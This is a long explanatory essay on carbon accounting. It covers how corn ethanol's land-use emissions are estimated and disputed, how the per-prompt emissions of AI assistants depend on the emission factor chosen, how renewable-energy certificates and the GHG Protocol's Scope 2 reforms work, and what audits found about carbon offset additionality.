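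Brander and colleagues propose using both methods, one after the other. Their example is a food company that buys fish from bottom trawlers. Under an attributional account, the company is responsible for part of the trawling, whether or not its purchases cause any of it, and has a baseline for its targets. The company then considers switching to farmed fish, which would cut the trawling in its account to zero. A consequential assessment shows that other companies would buy the trawled fish instead, so the switch would not reduce trawling. The company would do better to work with the trawlers' owners on less damaging gear.

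The National Academies likewise recommend attributional LCA for assigning emissions and consequential LCA for decisions. They add that using more of a fuel with a low official score could still raise emissions. Breakthrough Energy, Bill Gates's climate organisation, requested their review.

### How ethanol can clear land

Corn ethanol is the most thoroughly debated case in which a footprint and a consequence support different conclusions. The Renewable Fuel Standard, a US law from 2005 that Congress greatly expanded in 2007, requires refiners to use growing volumes of biofuel. Most of it has been corn ethanol, which is supposed to have life-cycle emissions at least 20% below gasoline's.

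The dispute is mainly about indirect land-use change, which works like this:

1. Distilleries buy more corn, and the price of corn rises.
2. People and livestock consume a little less, and farmers try to get more from each field.
3. Farmers also plant more corn, some of it in place of soybeans or wheat, so the prices of those crops rise too.
4. Higher prices lead farmers elsewhere, often in other countries, to plough up pasture, and ranchers who lose pasture may clear forest.
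5. The cleared plants and disturbed soil release carbon.

No one can observe this chain directly, because the cleared land may be on another continent and grow a different crop. Economists therefore simulate the world's farm markets with and without the extra ethanol, then spread the carbon over the fuel, usually assuming 30 years of production:

land-use emissions per MJ = total carbon released / (30 × MJ of extra fuel per year)

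The figure depends heavily on the choice of 30 years. It would be half as large if farmers kept supplying ethanol from the same land for 60 years.

Regulators often add the result to the fuel's supply-chain emissions to get a single score, called its carbon intensity. *The Future of Biofuels*, a report from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, points out that the two numbers are different in kind. The supply-chain figure is based on tracking physical inputs through farms and distilleries, while the result added to it is a prediction of how world markets will respond to a policy.

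Analysts mostly agree about ethanol's supply-chain emissions. *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (Lark, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) lists estimates from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and from GREET, a model that Argonne National Laboratory maintains. Excluding land-use change, the EPA estimate for ethanol is about 47 grams of CO2-equivalent per MJ and the GREET estimate is about 46, compared with 93 for gasoline. Ethanol therefore has higher emissions than gasoline if land-use change adds more than about 46 grams per MJ, and analysts disagree about whether it does.

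### From 167 years to 12 grams

Searchinger and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2008. According to Resources for the Future's *Indirect Land-Use Change*, they found that corn ethanol would nearly double emissions over the first 30 years and take 167 years to break even with gasoline.

These two numbers are consistent. Suppose ethanol emits a fifth less than gasoline each year, not counting emissions from clearing land. A break-even point of 167 years means that clearing the land releases as much carbon as ethanol saves in 167 years. After 30 years, 137 years' worth of that carbon has yet to be offset, which equals about 27 years of emissions from the gasoline that the ethanol replaced. Total emissions over the 30 years are therefore about 90% higher than if drivers had kept using gasoline.

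Later estimates were much lower. Many came from GTAP, a model of the world economy based at Purdue University. In 2010 Hertel and colleagues used it to estimate 27 grams per MJ, about 72% below Searchinger's figure but still enough to cancel the savings that analysts then credited to ethanol. By 2017, Taheripour and colleagues had reached 12 grams with an updated version. Modellers had added a category for pasture that was once cropland, which farmers could plough again cheaply and which would lose less carbon than forest. They had also revised how productive new cropland would be, and accounted for farmers harvesting more than one crop a year from the same field.

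Each change has a rationale, but the estimate of 12 grams isn't necessarily more accurate than the estimate of 27. Critics say GTAP has thousands of parameters, most of which lack empirical support.

The most contested parameter is how much yields rise when crop prices rise. Searchinger and colleagues assumed no net effect, while the later GTAP studies assumed that a 1% rise in price increases yields by 0.25%. If the price of corn rose by 31%, yields would rise by nearly 8% under the GTAP assumption. Across the roughly 32 million hectares that US farmers would otherwise plant with corn, that would add as much corn as another 2.5 million hectares would grow. Under Searchinger's assumption, that corn would have to come from more land, or people and animals would have to go without it.

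The economist Steven Berry argued in 2011 that the 0.25 figure came from outdated methods and that newer studies found smaller effects. But both the old and new studies measured short-run responses, and farmers can usually respond more when they have several years to adjust. Resources for the Future concludes that the evidence can't establish a precise value for any time frame, and that the right value may differ between models.

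Estimates also vary with how people are assumed to respond to food prices. If they cut back sharply when prices rise, farmers need less new land, so part of ethanol's apparent benefit comes from people eating less. Results also depend on which land a model allows farmers to convert. *Choices in land representation materially affect modeled biofuel carbon intensity estimates* (2022) tested this with three versions of the GCAM model. Putting 90% of non-commercial land off limits lowered the estimate by an average of 32%.

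To find out how much of the disagreement came from the models themselves, EPA ran the same scenarios through five of them and published the results in June 2023 (described on EPA's *Workshop on Biofuel Greenhouse Gas Modeling* page). The land-use results still differed substantially. In one model, ADAGE, extra corn ethanol slightly reduced land-use emissions, by 0.95 grams per MJ.

### Looking back instead of forward

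Lark and colleagues instead studied what US farmers had done between 2008 and 2016. They compared it with a counterfactual in which ethanol production met only the 2005 version of the law and was 5.5 billion gallons a year lower. They estimated that the extra demand raised corn prices by 31% and increased US cropland by 2.1 million hectares. The resulting loss of carbon was 398 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Spread over 30 years and 20.8 billion litres a year, at 21.46 MJ a litre, that is 29.7 grams per MJ. Nitrous oxide from extra fertiliser brought the total to 38.7 grams. In 2010, EPA had estimated −3.8 grams per MJ for US land.

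Lark and colleagues then put their figure for US land into three official estimates (grams per MJ, with the difference from gasoline):

| Source | Original estimate | With the new figure |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, 2010 projection for 2022 | 73.2 (−21%) | 115.7 (+24%) |
| California, 2019 | 71.0 (−24%) | 104.7 (+12.5%) |
| GREET, 2020 | 53.6 (−42%) | 90.3 (−3%) |

People usually quote the first row, often as "at least 24%" worse than gasoline. In the last row, ethanol is still slightly better than gasoline. Nearly all of the gap between those two rows comes from land outside the US, for which EPA estimated 30.1 grams and GREET's estimate was 5.4. Lark and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because they studied only US land, but the 24% already includes EPA's 30.1 grams for land abroad. They also say that replacing one number in other people's accounts is no substitute for a full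 reanalysis.

Their margins of error are too narrow as well. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in corn prices runs from 5% to 70%, and they didn't carry that uncertainty through to the emissions.

### The critics and the reply

*Taheripour et al. Comments on Lark et al. 2022 RFS Study* argues that the 2022 study combines loosely connected methods, overstates the carbon stored in the converted land and probably counts some nitrous oxide twice. The objection about carbon is the most important. Much of the converted land came from the Conservation Reserve Program, which pays farmers to keep fields under grass or other permanent cover, typically for 10 to 15 years. Critics say such fields haven't had time to store as much carbon as old grassland.

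In its *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022), USDA calculates that losing 320 million tonnes from 4.4 million acres comes to 72.7 tonnes an acre. If land can lose only what it gained during 15 years in the programme, each acre must have gained 4.85 tonnes a year, but USDA's model uses about 0.4. Even 30 years in the programme would require 2.4 tonnes a year.

In their reply to Taheripour and colleagues, Lark and colleagues say that many fields stay in the programme for longer than one contract. They add that their soil data include grassland with a history of ploughing or grazing. They deny counting nitrous oxide twice, saying that EPA's baseline for farm inputs leaves out the changes that come from converting land. They also criticise GREET for its estimate that ploughing up former cropland that had become pasture adds carbon to the soil, contrary to nearly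 all field observations.

A second dispute is over the counterfactual. Alarcon Falconi and colleagues (2022), in *Inconsistencies in domestic land use change study*, point out that in Lark's scenario without the expanded law, corn prices are below the cost of growing corn in 8 of 11 years. Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Falconi et al*, stand by their price analysis. USDA adds that ethanol use might have grown without the law. That matters more for judging the law than for judging a gallon of ethanol, because Lark and colleagues' estimate per gallon doesn't depend on why demand rose.

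Several participants have a stake in the answer, though that doesn't settle who is right about soil. Growth Energy, a trade group for ethanol producers, hosts a summary of Taheripour's critique and a review by Scully and colleagues (2021), which reports that estimates of ethanol's total emissions fell from about 105 grams per MJ in 2009 to about 52. Two of that review's authors also signed the letter about corn prices. Taheripour works on GTAP and his co-author Michael Wang on GREET, so both were defending models that give lower figures. USDA serves the farmers who grow the corn. On the other side, Lark and colleagues posted their reply on a University of Wisconsin lab's website. Several of them belong to a bioenergy research centre funded by the US Department of Energy, where one wouldn't expect to find opponents of biofuel.

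If USDA were right and Lark's 29.7 grams of land carbon were cut to a tenth, with everything else unchanged, ethanol's emissions would be 4% below gasoline's on EPA's baseline and 32% below on GREET's. On EPA's baseline, the soil estimate alone can therefore determine whether ethanol emits more or less than gasoline, but ethanol would still miss the law's 20% reduction target.

The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Commentary on the Volume Requirements for 2023 and Beyond* (2023) treats the question as open. It cites EPA's literature review, in which estimates of ethanol's total emissions ranged from 38 to 116 grams per MJ, compared with 84 to 98 for gasoline and diesel. The board found significant uncertainty about the sign of the law's climate effect as well as its size. Counting such estimates would not give a reliable probability, since several can come from successive versions of the same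 model.

Historical evidence is stronger for some other biofuels. Resources for the Future describes a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues used satellite data to examine demand for diesel made from vegetable oil. They estimated that this demand caused about a fifth of the conversion of forest to oil palm in Indonesia and Malaysia between 2002 and 2018, and that the fuel caused more emissions per MJ than fossil diesel.

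### What regulators do about it

California gives each fuel a land-use figure and includes it in the score that determines how many credits the seller earns. It lowered its figures in 2014 after an update to GTAP. Under the Renewable Fuel Standard, EPA uses land-use emissions mainly to decide whether a fuel qualifies, and it hasn't routinely updated its estimates after approving a fuel.

The European Union decided that the estimates were too uncertain to put into a score. Instead, it limits how much fuel from food and feed crops counts towards its renewable energy targets, which it can do without knowing whether the right figure is 12 grams or 40. The cap for each country is 7% of transport energy or one percentage point above its 2020 share, whichever is lower. The EU is also phasing out palm oil fuels by 2030 unless producers can certify them as low-risk.

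The international aviation scheme CORSIA uses two models to estimate land-use emissions. If their estimates differ by less than 8.9 grams per MJ, it takes the average. Otherwise, it takes the lower estimate and adds 4.45 grams, half of that threshold. So estimates of 10 and 16 produce a value of 13, while 10 and 30 produce 14.45. Once the gap reaches 8.9 grams, a further increase in the higher estimate doesn't change the value.

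In July 2025, the US Congress told the Treasury to leave indirect land-use change out of the tax credit for clean fuels, which pays producers more when a fuel's emissions score is lower. This in effect counts emissions from indirect land-use change as zero, below even GTAP's estimate of 12 grams. Resources for the Future reports broad agreement that indirect land-use change occurs, so omitting it is unlikely to give accurate results.

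Some researchers argue for choosing a figure near the top of the plausible range, because underestimating the damage may cost society more than overestimating it. But the exact figure may matter less than this argument suggests. *The social inefficiency of regulating indirect land use change due to biofuels* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2017) modelled a national fuel standard with and without a land-use figure, and found that including it lowered cumulative emissions from 2007 to 2027 by only a further 1.3 to 2.6%.

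Because of these policies, an AI assistant that looks up "the carbon intensity of corn ethanol" could find 54, 71 or 73 grams, all from official sources, without noticing that each figure includes a different judgement about land.

### What to tell a driver

Suppose a driver asks whether to buy E10, which is 10% ethanol, or gasoline with no ethanol. Researchers disagree about which has lower emissions, but the size of the difference is easier to estimate. Ethanol holds about a third less energy per litre than gasoline, so it supplies only about 7% of the energy in E10. If ethanol's emissions are between 38 and 116 grams per MJ, E10's emissions are between 4% lower and 2% higher than pure gasoline's. Even if ethanol doubled emissions, as Searchinger and colleagues nearly found, E10's would be only about 7% higher.

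The stakes are higher for E85, a blend for specially built cars. At 75% ethanol, the same estimates put it between about 40% better and 16% worse. An assistant shouldn't recommend it as a climate measure based on one official score.

All these comparisons assume that each MJ of ethanol replaces a full MJ of gasoline. But if drivers buy less gasoline, oil gets slightly cheaper and other people burn more of it, just as other shoppers buy some of the chicken that one person gives up. On EPA's original figures, each MJ of ethanol has to displace at least 0.79 MJ of gasoline to reduce emissions.

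Avoiding ethanol may not undo its damage either. Refiners still have to meet the national mandate, so they may sell the ethanol that one driver avoids to someone else. Land that farmers have cleared may also not return to forest or grassland when demand falls, so the harm from adding a gallon of demand can be larger than the benefit of removing one.

An assistant could tell the driver that experts disagree about whether corn ethanol is better or worse for the climate than gasoline, mainly because they disagree about how much land it causes farmers to clear. It could add that choosing between E10 and pure gasoline probably changes the driver's fuel emissions by a few percent at most. Driving 10% less is a safer way to cut emissions. Cheaper oil would offset part of the saving, but emissions would still fall whichever side is right about ethanol.

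## Electricity emissions and the footprint of an AI prompt

When someone asks an assistant whether to send it fewer prompts, the footprint of a prompt can again differ from the emissions that skipping it would avoid. *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025) reported that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of energy, about as much as nine seconds of television, and emits 0.03 grams of CO2-equivalent. Google measured the energy in its own data centres, but to convert it to emissions it also needed an emission factor, the grams of CO2-equivalent assigned to each kilowatt-hour (kWh). Analysts can choose this factor in at least four ways.

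### Four factors for the same kilowatt-hour

The grid average, which companies call the location-based factor, is the total emissions of a region's power plants divided by the electricity they generate. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's announcement, reports a factor of 345 grams per kWh for Google in 2024. At that rate, generating 0.24 Wh emits 0.083 grams.

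The short-run marginal factor is the emission rate of whichever plant increases its output when demand rises slightly. Wind, solar and nuclear plants usually generate as much as they can already, because their fuel costs are low. The extra power therefore tends to come from a gas plant, which might emit 400 grams per kWh, or a coal plant, which might emit 1,000. If the grid has more wind power than it can use, the factor is close to zero.

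If demand stays higher for years, power companies build new plants or keep old ones open, and the long-run marginal factor is the emission rate of that mix of plants. Suppose gas supplies 40% of the extra electricity and new wind and solar farms supply the rest. The factor is then 0.4 × 400 = 160 grams. If the extra demand keeps coal plants open instead, the factor could be well above the grid average.

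The market-based factor accounts for the clean power a company has paid for. Google's purchases lowered its factor from 345 grams per kilowatt-hour to 94, which works out to 0.023 grams per prompt. Elsworth and colleagues add 0.010 grams for making the hardware, and Google rounds the total to 0.03.

The table applies all four factors to Google's median prompt, to a Microsoft estimate of 0.31 Wh, and to a long query that uses ten times the Microsoft figure. The two marginal factors are the illustrative ones above, because Elsworth and colleagues give only the other two.

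| Factor | Grams per kWh | 0.24 Wh | 0.31 Wh | 3.1 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid average | 345 | 0.083 g | 0.107 g | 1.07 g |
| Short-run marginal (gas) | 400 | 0.096 g | 0.124 g | 1.24 g |
| Long-run marginal (40% gas) | 160 | 0.038 g | 0.050 g | 0.50 g |
| Market-based | 94 | 0.023 g | 0.029 g | 0.29 g |

The Decoder, a technology news site, objected that Google's "real" location-based factor is almost four times as high as the one Google used. That ratio is right, but only for electricity. With hardware emissions included, switching to the location-based factor raises the footprint from 0.033 to 0.093 grams, a little under three times as much. The location-based factor also fails to measure the real effect of a prompt. It is an attributional grid average, so it includes emissions from plants that would have run without the prompt.

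The short-run emissions factor is the right one for a single prompt. A person deciding whether to use AI less for the next few years should care more about the long-run factor, because lasting changes in demand affect what gets built. The long-run factor is the hardest to estimate, since it depends on what power companies will do over the next decade.

The market-based figure of 94 grams averages electricity that Google matches with clean power purchases and electricity that it doesn't, so it doesn't measure the effect of an extra kWh, however Google responds. If Google buys more clean power whenever it uses more electricity, the effect depends on whether those purchases cause anyone to build a new plant. If its purchases for the year are fixed, none of them match the extra kWh, and even Google would count it in its own accounts at roughly the full grid rate.

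Google's newer accounts show how much this average can change. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported 15.1 million tonnes of location-based electricity emissions for 2025, more than five times its market-based figure of 2.8 million tonnes. Both figures are attached to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*. Dividing each by Alphabet's energy use, nearly all of which is electricity, gives about 344 and 64 grams per kWh. With the 2025 factors, the market-based electricity footprint of a 0.24 Wh prompt would be a third lower, at 0.015 grams, although the prompt uses just as much energy and the grids are no cleaner on average.

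The footprint also depends on where Google handles the prompt. Clean-power purchases cut Alphabet's electricity emissions by 93% in North America but only 16% in the Asia-Pacific region. Alphabet still reports that 100% of its electricity comes from renewable sources because it calculates that figure from worldwide annual totals of purchases and consumption.

### What counts as a typical prompt

Google's median is the average energy per prompt for one model, not the energy of an individual prompt. Elsworth and colleagues divided the total energy use of each model behind Gemini by the number of prompts it answered, ranked the models by the result, and reported the average for the model that answered the middle prompt. A one-line question and a request for a long essay therefore count the same if they go to the same model.

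They chose the median because a small number of very demanding prompts can pull up the mean. The median is therefore a reasonable guide to the energy used by an ordinary question, but a poor guide to total energy use. If one model answered 60% of prompts at 0.24 Wh each and another answered the rest at 3 Wh each, the median would be 0.24 Wh and the mean 1.34 Wh. The Decoder complained that the figure also leaves out heavier work such as generating images and analysing documents.

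The Microsoft estimate comes from *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues. They modelled large, efficiently run systems and got a median of 0.31 Wh per query, with an interquartile range (the middle half of the estimates) of 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, so uncertainty about how much energy an ordinary query uses matters about as much as the choice between Google's two factors.

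The kind of query matters more. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that long reasoning and agentic queries, in which a model works through many steps, use more than ten times as much energy as ordinary ones. For example, if 10% of queries are of this kind and each uses 12 times the energy of an ordinary query, total energy use is 0.9 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.1 times what it would be if every query were ordinary.

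Long documents also increase a prompt's emissions. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* put a query with about 200 pages of input at almost 40 Wh. At Google's grid average, that emits 14 grams, as much as about 170 median Gemini prompts. The estimate is for GPT-4o, an older model, and Epoch AI thought it was almost certainly possible to process long inputs far more efficiently. An assistant can't give a useful answer about the footprint of a prompt without knowing whether the person asks quick questions or leaves an agent working on a codebase.

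Companies have published few new per-prompt figures since then. Google's sustainability site cites the company's 2026 environmental report but still relies on its May 2025 measurement, which Google says nobody has independently verified. OpenAI's *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025), updated in June 2026, rejects claims of 3 Wh per query and points readers to independent analysis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 0.34 Wh in June 2025 without explaining what it covered.

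A figure from May 2025 could be badly out of date. Elsworth and colleagues found that energy per median prompt had fallen by a factor of 33 in the preceding year. Efficiency may have improved further since then, but longer reasoning increases the energy used per prompt.

### What one more prompt adds

Even the 0.24 Wh is an average. The AI chips account for 0.14 Wh, ordinary processors and memory for 0.06, idle machines for 0.02, and cooling and other overhead for 0.02. Google keeps the idle machines ready for surges and breakdowns, so an extra prompt at a quiet time doesn't require more of them. Servers also handle prompts in batches, and adding one to a batch that would have run anyway probably takes less energy than average. But when many people send more prompts at busy times, Google needs more machines. The average is a reasonable first estimate for a person's use over a year.

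The effect of skipping a prompt also depends on how other people use the spare capacity. If a provider has too few chips to meet demand, skipping a prompt may only let it serve another customer sooner. The same kind of offset occurs when one person buys less chicken, the price falls, and other shoppers buy more, but nobody has published a cumulative elasticity factor for prompts.

Google's figure leaves out the energy used to train its models. Including a share of it would make the average footprint more complete, but an extra prompt can't change how much energy was used to train an existing model. More prompts could in principle affect future training, because companies may train larger models if they expect more use, but dividing past training energy by the number of prompts doesn't estimate that effect.

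The 0.010 grams for hardware covers only the making of the AI chips and the processors and memory that support them, spread over their use. Hardware looks much more important in company accounts. In Alphabet's 2025 figures, capital goods, which include servers and buildings, account for about 9 million tonnes (a total that also contains a small amount from customers using its products), three times the company's market-based electricity emissions. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's total emissions rose 18% in 2025, largely because of manufacturing AI hardware, while its electricity-related emissions fell 3% even though it used 37% more electricity.

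Those accounts count all of a server's manufacturing emissions in the year it is bought, so they rise sharply while a company is expanding. They also cover far more than Gemini. The marginal impact of a prompt works as it does with the cases of chickens. Most prompts don't trigger a server order, but the expected effect isn't zero.

The water figure, 0.26 millilitres per prompt, covers cooling at the data centre but not water that evaporates at power plants. How much of that water an extra prompt uses depends on which plant supplies the extra electricity, since a coal or gas plant with cooling towers evaporates more water than a wind farm, which uses almost none. Elsworth and colleagues contrast their figures with those of the French company Mistral, whose life-cycle assessment gives 45 millilitres and 1.14 grams of CO2-equivalent for a typical answer. Companies include different things in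 these studies, so the gap doesn't show that Mistral's model is 38 times worse for the climate.

### Counting the same wind farm twice

Market-based accounting relies on certificates. A wind or solar farm receives one for each unit of electricity it generates and can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. The buyer "retires" the certificate, so nobody else can use it, and reports an equal amount of its own electricity use as clean.

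Double counting can still occur if other companies on the grid use the average factor. For example, a grid might have 40 megawatt-hours (MWh) of wind power and 60 MWh of gas power, and emit 24 tonnes in total. One company uses 40 MWh, buys all the wind certificates and reports zero emissions. The other customers use 60 MWh, apply the grid average of 0.24 tonnes per MWh and report 14.4 tonnes. Together they report 9.6 tonnes less than the power plants emitted, because the wind power has lowered both footprints.

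To fix this, the other customers need to use a residual mix, which is the average of the electricity nobody has claimed. Here, the unclaimed electricity is all gas, at 0.4 tonnes per MWh, so they report 24 tonnes and the totals match. According to Alphabet's accounts, comprehensive residual-mix factors exist only for Europe, and the lack of them elsewhere may cause double counting.

Certificates can also make a claim clean without anyone being able to use the power. The rules come from the GHG Protocol, which sets the most widely used standards for corporate emissions. GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* gives the example of a building in California that can match its electricity use at night with certificates from daytime generation in Texas. ("Scope 2" is the category for emissions from purchased energy.)

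The proposed revision would require large companies to match certificates to their consumption hour by hour, and to buy them from plants that could plausibly deliver power to where they use it. If no residual mix is available, companies would have to use a fossil-fuel factor instead of the grid average. Smaller companies could keep matching annually.

Suppose a data centre uses 100 MWh by day and 100 MWh by night, and buys certificates for 200 MWh of solar power. Under the current rules, it can report zero emissions. Under hourly matching, only half its certificates would count, because solar power generated by day couldn't cover its use at night. If the residual mix were all gas, it would report 40 tonnes.

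The surplus solar power might still have cut emissions somewhere. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Technical Working Group Progress Update* proposes a separate measure, called Marginal Emissions Impact, to estimate how much fossil-fuel pollution a clean-energy purchase avoids. An extra 100 MWh of solar would count as 100 tonnes avoided if it displaced coal at the rate used above, 40 if it displaced gas, and zero if the grid already had more solar than it could use. The company would report this figure alongside its footprint, without subtracting it.

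Keeping the two separate fits Brander and colleagues' advice to use both kinds of assessment. Hourly matching would make a company's account of its electricity more believable, but it wouldn't measure the emissions one more prompt causes. To estimate those, an advisor needs to multiply the electricity the prompt uses by the kind of marginal factor used for the second measure.

Companies mostly dislike the hourly matching proposal. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports low support for it across nearly 1,100 responses. According to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*, 22% of respondents strongly favoured it, but only 12% of businesses did. Opponents worry about paperwork and say stricter rules would discourage companies from buying clean power at all. Supporters think looser rules let companies claim progress without financing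 new plants. The consultation collected opinions from interested parties, so it doesn't show which effect is larger.

In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's standards board asked for further work on several market-based approaches, and the organisation is also reconsidering how to report marginal effects. Argus Media, in *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026), expected a second consultation later in 2026 and a new standard in 2027. Google had already begun using time-stamped certificates in 2025, according to Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*. The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now. However, Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*, reports that it will require major energy users to disclose how closely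 their consumption matches renewable generation each hour.

### Does a tiny share stay tiny?

Whichever emissions factor an advisor picks, the emissions from an ordinary prompt are small. Masley argues in *For the climate, little things don't add up* that small emissions add up in tonnes across many people, but not as a share of the problem. If an activity accounts for 1% of one person's emissions and four identical people do it, it still accounts for 1% of the group's emissions. The common reply that small things add up when billions of people do them doesn't change this share, because including more people multiplies both the saving and the problem by the same number.

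The arithmetic is right for identical people. In general, an activity's share of world emissions is the average of its share of each person's emissions, weighted by how much each person emits. One person's share is a good guide to the world's only if that person is fairly typical. Private jets account for a large part of a few people's emissions and none of almost everyone else's, so neither group could estimate the world's share from their own.

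Masley's figures for AI seem to fail his own test. He puts 100 chatbot prompts a day at 0.007% of a person's daily emissions, but all AI at 0.07% of the world's, a share ten times as large. He explains the gap by saying that people use other kinds of AI without noticing, that Americans emit more than average, and that the average person worldwide uses AI and other things less. But less use of AI elsewhere would make the global share smaller.

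Most of the gap probably has a simpler cause. Masley appears to have mixed two footprints that differ by a factor of nine. Elsewhere in the post, he says 100 prompts emit 28 grams, including training and hardware. For 28 grams to be 0.007% of someone's daily emissions, that person would have to emit about 146 tonnes a year, but the average American emits roughly 17. Google's figure of 0.03 grams per prompt gives 3 grams for 100 prompts, which closely fits the 0.007%. Using 28 grams throughout gives about 0.06%, close to the global figure.

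That near match is partly luck, because the global figure covers every use of AI and most people send far fewer than 100 prompts a day. The global figure is also an estimate for 2024, and AI's electricity use has grown quickly since. Still, Masley is right that if something is a small part of a typical person's footprint, it usually isn't a large part of the world's.

A cut to a small share of someone's emissions can still be worth making if the person gives up little. Someone who sends 100 median Gemini prompts a day uses about 9 kWh a year, which emits 3 kilograms at the grid average, compared with the 220 to 360 kilograms saved by giving up chicken. If the prompts are useful, stopping is a poor way to help the climate. If each one is a long query that uses 3.1 Wh, the total is 39 kilograms, and it would be reasonable to switch off an agent that sends them if nobody reads its results.

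Masley's stronger point is that people will make only a few changes for the climate, and that someone who gives up a low-emission activity may replace it with something worse. A laptop drawing 30 watts uses 0.24 Wh in about half a minute, so someone who spends five minutes searching by hand to avoid a prompt may use more electricity than they save.

In the same post, Masley says that one person's emissions will "literally never matter" for the climate, even if they fly by private jet every day. This doesn't follow from the argument about shares, and it is wrong for the same reason as the claim that buying a chicken never matters. Warming rises roughly in proportion to the total CO2 emitted, so each tonne adds a little. If there are tipping points, nobody knows exactly where they are, and each tonne slightly raises the chance of crossing one.

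Masley supports the claim by noting that nobody will notice a difference in the weather, which shows that the effect is too small and spread out to detect. He also describes climate change as a collective action problem, in which individual sacrifices help only if many others join in. A person who cuts a tonne of emissions makes the whole sacrifice and gets almost none of the benefit, which is why people need laws and agreements. But the benefit to everyone else remains even if others refuse to act. Masley's own advice to skip flights and buy electric cars makes sense only if one person does some good by avoiding a tonne.

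## Would it have happened anyway? What audits of carbon offsets found

A traveller who doesn't want to give up a flight can pay someone else to avoid a tonne of emissions. According to The Conversation's *Worthless forest carbon offsets risk exacerbating climate change*, offsetting a return flight from London to New York with rainforest credits would appear to cost £16.44. The payment achieves something only if the benefit would not have occurred without it, a condition called additionality.

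### How a credit is made

A carbon credit represents one tonne of CO2-equivalent that a project has removed from the atmosphere or kept out of it. Most credits go through four steps:

1. A developer, such as a company that protects a forest, sets a baseline, which is an estimate of what emissions would be without the project.
2. Once the project is running, the developer measures its emissions and subtracts them from the baseline, along with any emissions the project has pushed elsewhere.
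3. An auditor checks the calculation.
4. A registry, such as Verra or Gold Standard, issues one credit per tonne. A buyer who wants to count the tonne against their own emissions then retires the credit, like a clean-power certificate.

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, compare what projects achieved with the credits they received:

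share of credits that are real = A × (B − P − L) / C

B is the baseline, P is the project's own emissions, L is leakage (the emissions it shifts elsewhere), C is the number of credits, and A is additionality, from 0 to 1. Suppose a developer reports a baseline of 100 tonnes, project emissions of 20 and no leakage, and receives 80 credits. If emissions would have been 60 tonnes without the project, and 10 tonnes leaked, the project saved 30 tonnes, so 38% of its credits are real. If the project would have gone ahead without selling credits, A is zero and none of its credits are real, however carefully the developer measured everything else.

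Nobody can observe the baseline B, because it describes a world without the project. Developers usually have some freedom in how they estimate it, and a higher estimate earns them more credits.

Leakage is also easy to underestimate. If a landowner stops selling timber, local mills may buy it from the next forest. Less timber on the market also raises the price, which leads owners elsewhere to cut more. *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?*, a review by Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025), cites estimates that this market leakage typically exceeds 70%. Yet of 86 forest projects in Colombia, Indonesia and Peru, 29 claimed no leakage and 28 deducted a median of 6%. If a project stops 100 tonnes of logging emissions and 70 reappear elsewhere, a developer who deducts 6% gets credit for 94 tonnes when the project saved only 30. Romm and colleagues expect less leakage from projects that reduce the demand for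 wood, such as those that provide better cookstoves.

The formula leaves out permanence. Much of the CO2 from a flight stays in the air for centuries, but a protected forest can burn down next summer. Registries set aside some credits as insurance against such losses. Probst and colleagues cite Holm and colleagues, who reassessed 57 forestry projects and found that developers had received 26.5% more credits on average than they should have, given the risk.

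Auditors should catch these problems, but developers usually choose and pay the auditors. Romm and colleagues report that one firm audited the projects behind 78% of the credits in Joint Implementation, a scheme that let richer countries trade credits under the Kyoto Protocol. In a random sample, additionality claims were implausible for 77% of the projects that firm approved, compared with 12% of those approved by other auditors. Registries have a similar conflict of interest because they earn fees on each credit they issue.

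Even an independent auditor would struggle to judge additionality, because only the developer really knows whether the project needed the money. Joining a scheme is also cheapest for companies that were going to build anyway, so it tends to attract the projects that least need the money, a problem economists call adverse selection. Romm and colleagues cite research on Chinese manufacturers which concluded that this can occur even when regulators monitor emissions almost perfectly.

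### What 2,346 projects achieved

Probst and colleagues looked for studies that compared projects with a credible counterfactual, such as a control group or a factory's records from before it could earn credits. They found 14 studies of 2,346 credited projects and 51 studies of similar work that had never earned credits. The headline result comes only from the 14, although Romm and colleagues attribute it to all 65. The other 51 help explain the result. In trials of uncredited cookstoves, for example, savings varied widely and rarely reached the levels that credited projects claim.

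The analysis by Probst and colleagues covers 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those ever issued. They estimate that 812 million do not represent real reductions. That leaves 160 million, or about 16% (the paper reports "less than 16%", but its rounded totals give 16.5%).

| Project type | Credits matched by real reductions | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% | Factories made extra waste gas |
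| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Baselines exaggerated the threat |
| SF6 destruction | 16% | Factories made far more waste gas |
| Cookstoves | 11% | Developers overstated stove use and fuel savings |
| Wind power in China | None detected | Companies would have built the wind farms anyway |
| Improved forest management in the US | None detected | Owners were already cutting less than average |

HFC-23 and SF6 are potent greenhouse gases that some chemical plants produce as waste. Destroying them costs money and earns nothing without credits, so these projects were probably additional. But a plant that produced more waste could destroy more and earn more credits. Two plants made less HFC-23 during periods when they couldn't claim credits for it. Plants in Russia abruptly increased their waste once it became profitable, and waste at the SF6 plants reached up to 85 times the standard international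 estimate.

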